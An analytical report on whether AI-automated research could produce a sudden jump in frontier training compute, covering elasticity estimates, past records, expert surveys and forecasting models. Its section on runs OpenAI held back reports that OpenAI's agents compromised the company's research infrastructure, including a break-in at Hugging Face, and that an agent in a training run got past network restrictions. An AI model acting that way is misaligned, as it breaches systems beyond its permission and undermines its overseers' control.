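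In the first version of the model, research effort depends on labour and total research compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, which makes them good substitutes. In the second version, compute matters only through the number of experiments the company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

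The difference matters a great deal to a developer considering a large run. Suppose that AI gives it ten times as much research labour, and that labour and compute counted equally beforehand. Moving half the experimental chips to the large run would then reduce research effort by only about 11% if the elasticity is 2.58, but by 50% if the elasticity is zero.

In the second version, a larger run also increases the compute needed for each near-frontier experiment. If the developer increases its main run tenfold and keeps the same research compute, it can run only a tenth as many of these experiments, so the jump in training compute would slow the research that made the jump attractive.

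The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's later estimates suggest that OpenAI used most of its R&D compute that year for experiments and other research. The assumption also makes research compute rise in proportion to training compute, which probably pushes the second estimate towards zero. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

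Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this question mixed. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at frontier scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs. If AI systems became much better at such extrapolation, a developer could enlarge its largest run without enlarging its experiments as much.

If a shortage of experiments slowed software progress, the best run length would increase again. The developer would then have less reason to wait for better algorithms before starting a large run, even though the chips for it had become more valuable elsewhere.

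AI researchers also need chips, and OpenAI has already been moving research compute towards internal coding assistance. A larger training run may be a better use of chips than running more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues derive from older studies that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth 16% to 35% more AI researchers. A tenfold increase in training compute has come with about 15 extra points, so it would be worth 9 to 90 times as many researchers of the old quality.

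Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with ten times the compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters, and the compute needed to run it rises roughly in proportion. The net gain would still be about 3x to 28x on the same number of research chips. The range is wide because the calculation combines two studies with different tasks and generations of models. Even so, it suggests that a developer should not use all its spare chips to run more copies of its current AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's compute could already support the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level, and many of them would duplicate each other's work.

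### Findings that would tip the choice

Developers could measure how the gain from new algorithms changes with scale by training pairs of models, one with the old algorithms and one with the new, at several sizes up to perhaps a hundredth of their largest run. A gain that stayed constant as the runs grew would favour short runs and quick retraining. If the gain kept growing, a software breakthrough would increase the demand for compute, and the developer would have a strong reason to attempt a jump. These experiments would need to include reinforcement learning, which the existing evidence leaves out.

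Records of how released models improve would also help. If most of the gain between two versions came from further training of the same underlying model, developers could start a long run without worrying much that it would become obsolete. If they had to keep restarting pretraining to benefit from new methods, a tenfold acceleration in software progress would push them towards runs of about a month.

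To find out whether researchers can replace experiments, Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Using AI labour would make the test cheaper. A company could also run a less expensive survey, asking its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If extra researchers helped almost as much as extra compute, the company could move chips from experiments to a large run without slowing its research much.

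The answer may also change during an intelligence explosion. While algorithms are improving very quickly, a long run risks becoming obsolete before it finishes. As the easy improvements run out, g falls and the best run length rises again, from 33 days at ten times today's pace to 11 months at today's pace. A developer would therefore have the strongest reason for a very large run once software progress begins to slow, unless the new algorithms need scale to work at all.

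## The record of past jumps and of automated research so far

The compute used in the largest training run has jumped well above the trend at least once, in 2017, and self-improving AI did not contribute. Developers have since handed much of their coding to AI, but no known run has exceeded the trend by nearly as much.

### The large models of 2015 to 2017

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 milestone AI systems published since 1952. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 21 months, close to Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density about every two years. After that it doubled about every six months. Growth sped up around 2010, but there was no visible jump in the level of compute.

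A jump seems to have followed in late 2015, when a few companies began to train far larger models. The first was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Sevilla and colleagues put the gap between these models and the rest at 10- to 100-fold in their abstract but 100- to 1,000-fold in their conclusion. The training compute of smaller models continued to double every five to six months. The paper's explanation is that the large models came from big corporations, whose budgets "presumably" let them break the previous trend.

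The evidence for a separate class of large models is thin. The researchers first picked out the large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. The class has fewer than 20 models, and the researchers say they are not confident in the distinction.

The clearest past jumps in training compute are two successors of AlphaGo, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) finds that both used more than ten times the compute of any earlier model. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, according to an earlier analysis that Sevilla and colleagues cite. That puts AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in October 2017. Extending the trend backwards from GPT-3 at 4.5x a year gives 6 × 10²¹ FLOP for the same month, so AlphaGo Zero used about 33 times the trend value (25 times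 if growth is 4x a year, 44 times at 5x).

AlphaGo Zero's training compute meets this report's definition of a jump by a wide margin. The trend line reached that level in early 2020. That year Google published Meena, a chatbot that was the next model of similar scale in Rahman and colleagues' data.

DeepMind had a training method that could use a great deal of compute. Most of the operations went into simulating games, which produced the data the system learned from, so the run didn't need more human examples. Spare chips were also plentiful. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that AI experiments before 2018 were small relative to the available hardware, and that runs beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters at the time.

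In 2017, a company could make a training run 33 times above trend without the cost being noticed outside the field. At late-2023 prices, 10²³ FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most of that slack is now gone. A jump in September 2026 would have occupied 13 million H100s for 90 days, at a cost of about $56 billion at $2 per chip-hour, or $28 billion with 8-bit numbers. OpenAI's compute budget for all of 2026 was $50 billion.

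### Tests for a break in the trend

In 2024, Epoch AI tested whether a plain exponential still best described growth in training compute. It compared the exponential with three alternatives: a change in the growth rate at some date, a sudden break in the level, and hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. The simplest equations for an intelligence explosion predict hyperbolic growth. Epoch compared the models mainly by a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

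For all notable models since 2010, an exponential trend fit the growth in training compute best, but only narrowly. When Epoch AI drew 1,000 random resamples of the data, a trend with a change in growth rate beat the exponential in 42% of them, and a trend with a sudden break did so in 46%. An acceleration is therefore possible, but the result gives little reason to believe in one.

The pattern was different for the ten largest models at any given time. A curve with a change in growth rate or a break fit their training compute better than an exponential in every resample, but the change was a slowdown around 2018. Hyperbolic growth fit worse than the exponential in every resample. Frontier training compute up to May 2024 therefore did not look like the approach to an explosion.

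The evidence for a past jump in frontier training compute depends on the two AlphaGo systems. A sudden break fits the data best if they are included, but a gradual change of slope fits slightly better if they are left out. Epoch AI prefers to leave them out because game-playing systems are unusual. That is sensible for estimating a growth rate, but someone forecasting the largest training run would want to know about such outliers, because a method that removes them would also remove the next jump.

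The tests also take a long time to detect a change in growth. From February 2022 to May 2024, the estimated growth rate was 4.4x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. The tests could not have ruled out growth at the top of that range, which would have brought the training compute of typical models to about ten times the old trend by the end of the period. Compute estimates for individual models give much earlier warning, provided someone can make them.

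Rapid growth in one category of model can also look like a jump when that category is only catching up with others. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year between mid-2017 and May 2024. Among the largest language models, growth slowed to about 5x a year once they caught up with the rest of the frontier, around 2020.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Since GPT-3, the training compute of every record-setting model with a usable estimate has been close to the trend. The table again extends that trend from GPT-3 at 4.5x a year. Most of the compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

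| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Trend on that date | Multiple of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 2 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²¹ | 33 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.8 |

GPT-5 is missing from the table because it set no record. OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Earlier models in the series had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. Even that would have been only about a third above the trend in August 2025.

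Epoch AI attributes this to post-training, the stages after pretraining in which developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason. OpenAI had not yet worked out how to use far more compute productively in post-training, and competition left too little time for a larger effort. GPT-4.5 had also provided little evidence in favor of larger models. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

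Reasoning models were probably the biggest software advance of those years, and OpenAI first used them to make its flagship training run smaller. This is only one case, and total spending on research compute still rose, but it is the closest thing on record to a test of how a developer reacts to a sudden improvement in algorithms.

Epoch AI also predicted that the next flagship would go back to using more compute than GPT-4.5, which appears to have been right. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI said Astra came from its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI did not give the run's length or FLOP count.

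Even this suggests that a jump is very unlikely. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips could match 13 million H100s only if each chip were about 130 times as fast as an H100. If the run lasted twice as long and used 8-bit numbers, each chip would still have to be 32 times as fast. Astra could be a jump only if OpenAI used millions of chips, which it would be strange to describe as "more than 100,000".

It is much harder to say whether Astra was on trend. A hundred thousand H100s would have performed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, less than Grok 4's training compute. Newer chips and a longer run could have raised the total severalfold, perhaps to the trend level of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. No developer has published the training compute of a closed model released in 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues call the estimates for models since 2024 uncertain.

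As a result, nobody outside the companies can say how much of the recent progress comes from compute and how much from software. In past data, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The eightfold gap between Grok 4 and the trend level for September 2026 would therefore correspond to 13 or 14 points, almost exactly a year's progress at the recent rate. If the largest runs of 2026 stayed near Grok 4's size, nearly all of that year's gain must have come from better software, whereas if they were on trend, compute could account for nearly all of it. The strength of the software loop depends on this split, which is why Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish training compute.

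Spending data give some evidence of compute growth up to late 2026. According to Epoch AI's figures, budgets are growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Computing power per dollar is improving by about 1.35x a year, so their compute is growing roughly 5.4x and 4x a year respectively, which is about the rate needed to stay on the old trend. A jump paid for by new money would cause a sharp break in these budgets, and there has been none so far.

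### How much research AI now does

Automation has moved much faster than training compute. By Anthropic's own count, Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development by August 2026. Anthropic also reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has claimed that AI writes 80% of his company's code too. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* points out that a significant body of research casts doubt on taking such internal figures at face value.

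OpenAI has published the most detail on automated research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision) were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the human staff's working time.

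An agent's day of work is not yet worth as much as a person's. If it were, OpenAI's research labour would have quadrupled. In the first half of 2026, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Much of the agents' work was writing research code, giving technical help and monitoring runs, and only a tiny fraction of their output was high-level planning. Fewer researchers now ask colleagues for help with broken infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding office hours for it.

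The models are improving at this kind of work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes an internal set of tests based on real research tasks, such as debugging, speeding up kernels and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that generation, scored 57.9% on the combined index, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. Because OpenAI wrote, ran and marked the tests, the scores give outsiders better evidence that the models improved than of how much they improved.

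This activity has not produced a comparable acceleration in progress. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. OpenAI thinks its agents are meaningfully speeding up research, but expects overall progress to lag behind the usage figures because other parts of the process, including compute, become bottlenecks. Among OpenAI researchers who ran experiments, the number of experiments per person was higher in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI also had many more chips, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

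The record cannot show directly whether automation makes training runs larger, because the data on training compute barely overlap with the data on automated research. Usable compute estimates end with Grok 4 in July 2025. Brockman dates the turning point for coding models to December 2025, when he says they went from handling about 20% of typical engineering tasks to about 80%. A direct test would need compute figures for these newer models, which developers have been most secretive about.

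### Research compute moves towards inference

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on "internal coding inference", which means running coding agents for its own staff, had risen 100-fold in six months. The company added that such figures don't measure research progress on their own.

The number measures growth in a share, which can't exceed 100%, so the starting share was at most 1% and may have been far less. OpenAI's total computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, so it roughly doubles in six months. The compute left for training and experiments would still have grown 1.8-fold if coding inference ended the period at 10% of research compute, but not at all if it ended at 50%.

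Spending figures suggest that agents still use a small share of research compute. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. If 1,000 researchers averaged $3,000 a day, they would use about $1.1 billion of inference a year. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget goes to research, that is about 4% of the research total, and less if customer prices include a profit. The number of researchers and the average are guesses, but they would have to be several times too low for agents to be using a large share of the compute.

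AI agents doing research have not yet crowded out training runs, although they are heading in that direction. OpenAI found that median use of its coding agent, Codex, in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Another tenfold rise in the agents' share of compute would take it from 4% to 40%. Chips running agents would have to be reassigned before a larger training run could use them, and agents also increase demand for chips by making it easy to run more experiments.

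The shift matters for a jump in training compute because it shows what a developer does when its AI becomes more useful for research. OpenAI could have put all its extra research compute into one larger training run, but it spent a quickly growing share on running the models it already had. AI 2027 forecast the same shift, though for systems much more capable than today's.

### Runs that OpenAI held back

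In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also showed that a developer may decline to do a training run it already has the chips for. On 20 July, it discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, in an episode that included a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It shut down the service that its training runs relied on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

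Fortune (2026) reported in mid-August that smaller training runs and other research were continuing. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, but kept holding back some smaller experimental runs. In late September it announced another, broader pause for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past network restrictions. The pauses did not delay new versions for long. Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November.

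If the large run was on hold from 20 July to 28 August, the trend in training compute rose by about 17% in that time. A precautionary pause of five or six weeks would hardly show in a chart of record runs, and only pauses of many months would change the trend noticeably.

OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments on 7 August, after early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

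These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads that OpenAI analysed. Total use fell by only about 2% because researchers found other work for the chips almost immediately. This supports the view that a developer can move compute between uses within days. A developer that postpones a large run also doesn't build up a reserve for an even larger one later, because other work takes up the chips and any unused time is lost.

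OpenAI's reasons were about safety, so the episode is weak evidence that a developer would turn down a large run that looked safe and profitable. GPT-5 is better evidence for that. But the trouble came from capable agents working in training environments, and any developer that automates its research will have many more such agents. A company whose AI has just become much better at research may have to spend the first months securing its systems before starting its largest run, and rivals with weaker safeguards might not wait.

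## Expert surveys and published scenarios

No developer has fully automated its research yet, so nobody has observed how that would affect training runs. Several groups have tried to predict the effect by polling forecasters or writing detailed scenarios. Most of these forecasts are about how fast AI will improve, and progress could speed up without a jump in training compute. The few forecasts about the size of training runs are mostly old or based on the views of a handful of people.

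### The METR pilot study

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems handle long tasks, ran the most relevant survey with the Forecasting Research Institute (METR, 2025). The respondents were eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on general forecasting questions. One of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a related field, and three more had research experience in machine learning.

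The main question was how likely effective compute was to grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be three times the earlier pace. The experts' median answer was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

METR defined growth in effective compute between an older model and a newer, better one as the factor by which a team would have had to increase compute to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms. METR assumed the team would have about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale.

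The 20% and 8% refer to effective compute, which combines hardware and software, so they are not forecasts of larger training runs. If training compute grew 4.2x a year after 2018 and algorithmic efficiency 3x, effective compute grew 12.6x a year, or about 4 million-fold in six years. At the old pace, two years would bring only a 160-fold increase, so fitting six years of growth into two would put effective compute 25,000 times above its trend. Even with a tenfold jump in training compute, software would have to supply the remaining factor of 2,500.

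Both groups of forecasters thought that growth in physical compute was unlikely to accelerate significantly, and that improvements made after the main training phase were the most likely to speed up.

METR also asked how the answers would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. The surveyed experts considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

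In a group of eight, one or two changed answers can shift the median noticeably. METR calls the results suggestive and some of the averages fragile, because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. A few also seem to have understood the definitions differently.

Later reports have repeated the numbers less carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the event as six years of "advancement" compressed into two, and writes that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in the month-long-project scenario, although only the superforecasters' estimates did. Cunningham and colleagues list the survey among the best evidence for acceleration, although both medians put the probability of a threefold acceleration below 50%.

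*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a much larger survey, also asked about rapid progress without mentioning compute. One question was whether AI doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent did not expect this but gave it substantial credence. In answer to another question, respondents gave a median 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of outperforming them at every task, the same as in 2016 and 2022.

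### Clark's estimate of automated research

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement, done by a system that could plausibly build its own successor, will happen by the end of 2028. He put the chance for 2027 at 30%.

Clark's case rests on public benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of research papers from their code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI systems fine-tune small language models, the best systems scored 25–28% by April 2026, compared with 51% for versions tuned by human researchers. Clark thinks AI still lacks radical new ideas, but argues that the field mostly advances by making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. He expects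 AI to be able to do that engineering.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the median expert forecasts artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition requires AI to beat most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both forecasts can be right, because AI could learn to do AI research decades before it could do every other desk job.

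Clark gives no forecast of training compute, and his estimate implies very little about it because it covers only the first of the five steps from better AI to a bigger run. He expects the first demonstration to involve a model well below the frontier, because frontier models cost so much more to train, so the event he forecasts could begin with a small run. His description of research gives some reason to expect larger runs later. If AI takes over the routine of scaling up and repairing what breaks, it will keep needing more compute. Benchmarks of research skill can't show whether anyone can supply the chips.

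### Forecasts of the largest run

Forecasting platforms have asked directly about physical training compute, but mostly with questions that would not show whether forecasters expect a jump. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened in September 2025 and covers whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. At 4.5x a year, the trend from GPT-3 passed that level in October 2025 and reaches about 10²⁸ by the deadline. A run at a tenth of the trend could therefore produce a "yes", while a jump would require 100 times the threshold. The answer also depends on a statement by the developer or an estimate from Epoch AI, so forecasters have to predict disclosure as well as compute.

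In February 2025, the median cost forecasts on Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, which had 25 forecasters, were $368 million for 2024 and $873 million for 2026. At that pace, spending grows about 1.5x a year and compute, with better hardware, grows roughly 2x a year, less than half the historical rate. The median for 2030 was $1 billion, the top of the question's scale. Even an on-trend run in September 2026 would have cost about $5.6 billion at $2 per H100-hour, so the scale could not capture a jump.

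The Metaculus question *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%* asks how large the largest training run will be before that year. GWP is gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. In June 2026, the median answer was 5.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which the trend would reach in mid-2031. The range shown was 4.1 × 10²⁸ to 1.1 × 10³⁹ FLOP, and only eight people had answered.

Whether that median implies a jump depends on when explosive growth arrives. If it came in 2029, a run of that size would be far above the trend. The forecast on a separate Metaculus question is that transformative AI will arrive in June 2039. Reaching 5.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by then would require growth of only about 2x a year from Grok 4. Different people answered the two questions, so combining them gives a rough guide at best.

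Experts also seem to expect no sudden burst of data centre construction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expects 92 GW of hyperscale data centre capacity worldwide at the end of 2030, up from 36 GW in 2024. Superforecasters expect 86 GW. The experts' figure implies growth of 17% a year. AI computing power can grow much faster than data centre capacity, because chips become more efficient and AI takes over space from other uses. But a self-improving chip industry would presumably need capacity to rise more steeply.

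### How earlier compute forecasts turned out

Past forecasts have missed by more than the factor of ten that defines a jump. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) surveyed AI experts, and their median forecast gave a probability above 75% that a compute trend OpenAI identified in 2018 would continue for ten years. That trend was a doubling every 3.4 months, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Had it continued from AlphaGo Zero, it would have produced a training run of more than 3 × 10³¹ FLOP by July 2025, almost 70,000 times the compute of Grok 4. The experts were extrapolating from the years just before frontier growth slowed.

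Three years later, forecasters instead underestimated training costs. Hadshar compares Epoch AI's figures with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. OpenAI probably spent about $390 million on GPT-4.5. The superforecasters also expected spending to grow by 6–11% a year, compared with 34–91% in Epoch AI's default assumptions.

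Shorter-term forecasts of AI capabilities have been more accurate. Epoch AI checked a survey that asked people to predict 2025 scores on five benchmarks related to AI research, and found the median forecast mostly accurate. A sudden jump in compute several years away is harder to predict, because benchmark scores usually improve in small steps and a year leaves little time for surprises.

A median would also hide a jump that forecasters considered possible but unlikely. If everyone gave a 15% chance to a run at ten times the trend, the median forecast could still match the trend. A useful survey would include a direct question about that probability, then repeat it assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The difference between the two answers would measure how much forecasters think automated research matters for training compute. METR's pilot had almost this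 design, but its conditional questions were about effective compute.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extends existing trends to the end of the decade and gives substantial automation of research as one credible reason they might not hold.

### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

In April 2025, Romeo Dean published the compute forecast for AI 2027, a scenario with extremely fast software progress. Unlike the surveys, the forecast describes what happens to chips and training runs while AI takes over AI research.

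Dean expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25x a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Producing more chips contributes 1.65x a year, limited by advanced packaging and memory, and better chips contribute 1.35x. Dean expects the leading company's share of the stock to grow about 1.5x a year, so its compute grows 3.4x a year. Dean also expects the company to change how it uses that compute over the same period.

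| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Experiments gain the most because AI researchers become abundant while the chips to test their ideas stay scarce. For the same reason, Dean keeps the share of compute for running AI researchers at 6%. He expects training compute to stay roughly constant in 2027, partly because the company would be reluctant to copy its model to more sites, where someone might steal it.

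The table compares the scenario's training runs with the trend from GPT-3. In 2027 the company stops doing large pretraining runs and keeps training the model it already has, so the table adds the compute used to train Agent-3 and Agent-4 to Agent-2's.

| Model in the scenario | End of training | Total training compute | Multiple of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | May 2025 | 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.8 |
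| Agent-1 | February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 |
| Agent-2 | March 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2.3 |
| Agent-3 | August 2027 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 1.8 |
| Agent-4 | December 2027 | 4 × 10²⁸ | 1.5 |

None of these runs comes close to a sudden jump in training compute, and the multiple falls just as software progress accelerates. In the scenario, AI progresses at four times its normal speed in early 2027 and at 2,000 times by the end of the year.

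The falling share of compute used for training explains only part of this. If the company put all its chips into one new run in the last quarter of 2027, the run would get about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, again only 1.5 times the trend. The company's compute grows 3.4x a year while the trend rises 4.5x, so even using every chip for one run would produce a smaller jump relative to the trend each year.

Dean's hardware estimates have held up well. He expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100 equivalents in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI grew from 386,000 to 1.7 million that year, an average of about 0.9 million if growth was steady. Dean also expected the leading company to use around 10 GW at the end of 2027, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for that year.

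Publicly known training runs have so far fallen short of the scenario. Grok 4, the largest with a usable estimate, used half as much compute as Agent-0 and finished later. The shortfall may come from Dean's assumption that OpenAI spent 40% of its 2024 compute on training runs. He labels his section on compute use a best guess. Epoch AI later estimated that final runs took about 7% of that year's compute spending. The two categories may not match exactly, since Dean's could include runs that never led to a release, but the gap is large. OpenAI may have been spending most of its research compute on experiments and data well before AI could do much of the research.

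The scenario has no jump mostly because of what it assumes about hardware. Dean assumes that AI improves chip design in 2027, but only enough to raise the average new chip's computing power per unit of chip area from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100. The AI Futures Project's later forecasting model doesn't test that assumption because it leaves out automated hardware research. A newer scenario, Europe 2031, bases its global compute projections heavily on those of AI 2027, so the agreement between the two adds little independent evidence.

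## How a jump would change compute forecasts

Forecasts of training compute usually extrapolate from past growth and leave out self-improving AI. A forecaster who thinks a jump is possible therefore has to add it to the forecast, either by changing a model's inputs or by assigning the jump a probability.

### A forecast built from shares

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate how many AI models will exceed various levels of training compute by the end of 2028. Their model implies that the largest run of a year is

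largest run = compute for all AI work × training's share × largest model's share of training

Compute for all AI work grows 4.1x a year, a weighted average of two rates. The combined training compute of notable models grew 6.3x a year from 2017 to 2023, and this rate gets a quarter of the weight. The rest goes to the 3.4x in Dean's forecast for AI 2027. But Dean's 3.4x is for the leading company, and he expects the total computing power of the world's AI chips to grow only 2.25x a year. Using that rate instead would lower the average to about 3.3x and make the largest run of 2028 about a third as large.

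The share of compute used to train released models falls from 40% in 2025 and 2026 to 30% in 2027 and 2028. The simulation draws the largest model's share of training compute at random between 5% and 50%, with a median of about 16%. Historically, this share has ranged from about 10% in 2024 to 46% in 2020, when GPT-3 came out.

Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of the largest run's compute. Training the notable models of 2023 took 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. With five years of growth and the smaller training share, the total reaches about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2028. The largest run would use 16% of that, or 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

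To count the smaller models, Kumar and Manning assume that developers will keep dividing training compute among models of different sizes as they did from 2017 to 2023. About 90% goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and about 9% to models in the next factor of ten. The simulation draws random models from each size range until the models use up that range's compute. It repeats the whole forecast 1,000 times.

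| Training compute above | 5th percentile | Median number of models by end of 2028 | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| 10²⁶ | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| 10²⁷ | 9 | 27 | 56 |
| 10²⁸ | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 10²⁹ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These ranges are probably too narrow at the top. Even without a jump, the trend from GPT-3 reaches 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2028, but the forecast has no model of that size even at its 95th percentile. Kumar and Manning tested their forecasting model on 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within its 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but they had also used data from those years to build the model.

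The model includes AI automation only as a reason for less training. Kumar and Manning treat Dean's fall to 20% by the end of 2027 as an aggressive scenario for automation and use 30% instead. In their appendices, they vary the growth rate, the two shares and the distribution of model sizes, but include no case in which AI speeds up the growth of compute. The median number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP ranges from 137 to 359 across these variations. The paper prints identical results for two of the variations, so at least one set of results must be wrong.

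Kumar and Manning also excluded past jumps from the model's data. They removed the AlphaGo systems as outliers and disregarded 2018, when a single model used 78% of the year's known training compute. Without these exclusions, a 50% cap on the largest model's share would be hard to justify.

### Raising the shares

In this model, a jump can come from an increase in either share. Raising the largest model's share of training compute from 16% to 50% makes the largest run 3.2 times as large. Raising training's share of all compute from 30% to 100% multiplies that by 3.3, so the two changes together make the largest run about ten times as large.

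The largest run would then take half of all AI compute, compared with about 5% in the baseline. The other half would train other models, leaving nothing for customers, experiments or AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so no single company could come close to that share by reassigning its own chips to one run.

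The possible gain depends heavily on the share of compute that training is assumed to start with. If that share were 20%, as Dean expects for late 2027, raising it to 100% would increase training compute by a factor of 5. GATE, Epoch AI's economic model, has 70% of compute going to training in 2028, which leaves a factor of only 1.4. Multiplying by the 3.2x from the largest model's share gives a total of about 16x in the first case and 4.5x in the second. Forecasters who expect automated research to draw compute away from training should therefore expect a larger possible jump if that compute is suddenly moved back.

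The model also greatly underestimates total AI compute. Kumar and Manning base their total on the training compute of known models, which implies about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for all AI work in 2025. OpenAI's fleet alone averaged about 0.9 million H100 equivalents that year, enough for 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Using "100%" of the model's compute would therefore take less than half of the world's chips, so chip counts are a better guide to what a jump would require.

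Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) avoids this problem by calculating the size of the largest training run from the money invested, the chips it buys and how long the run lasts. In the median scenario, growth continues at 4.6x a year, leading to a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030.

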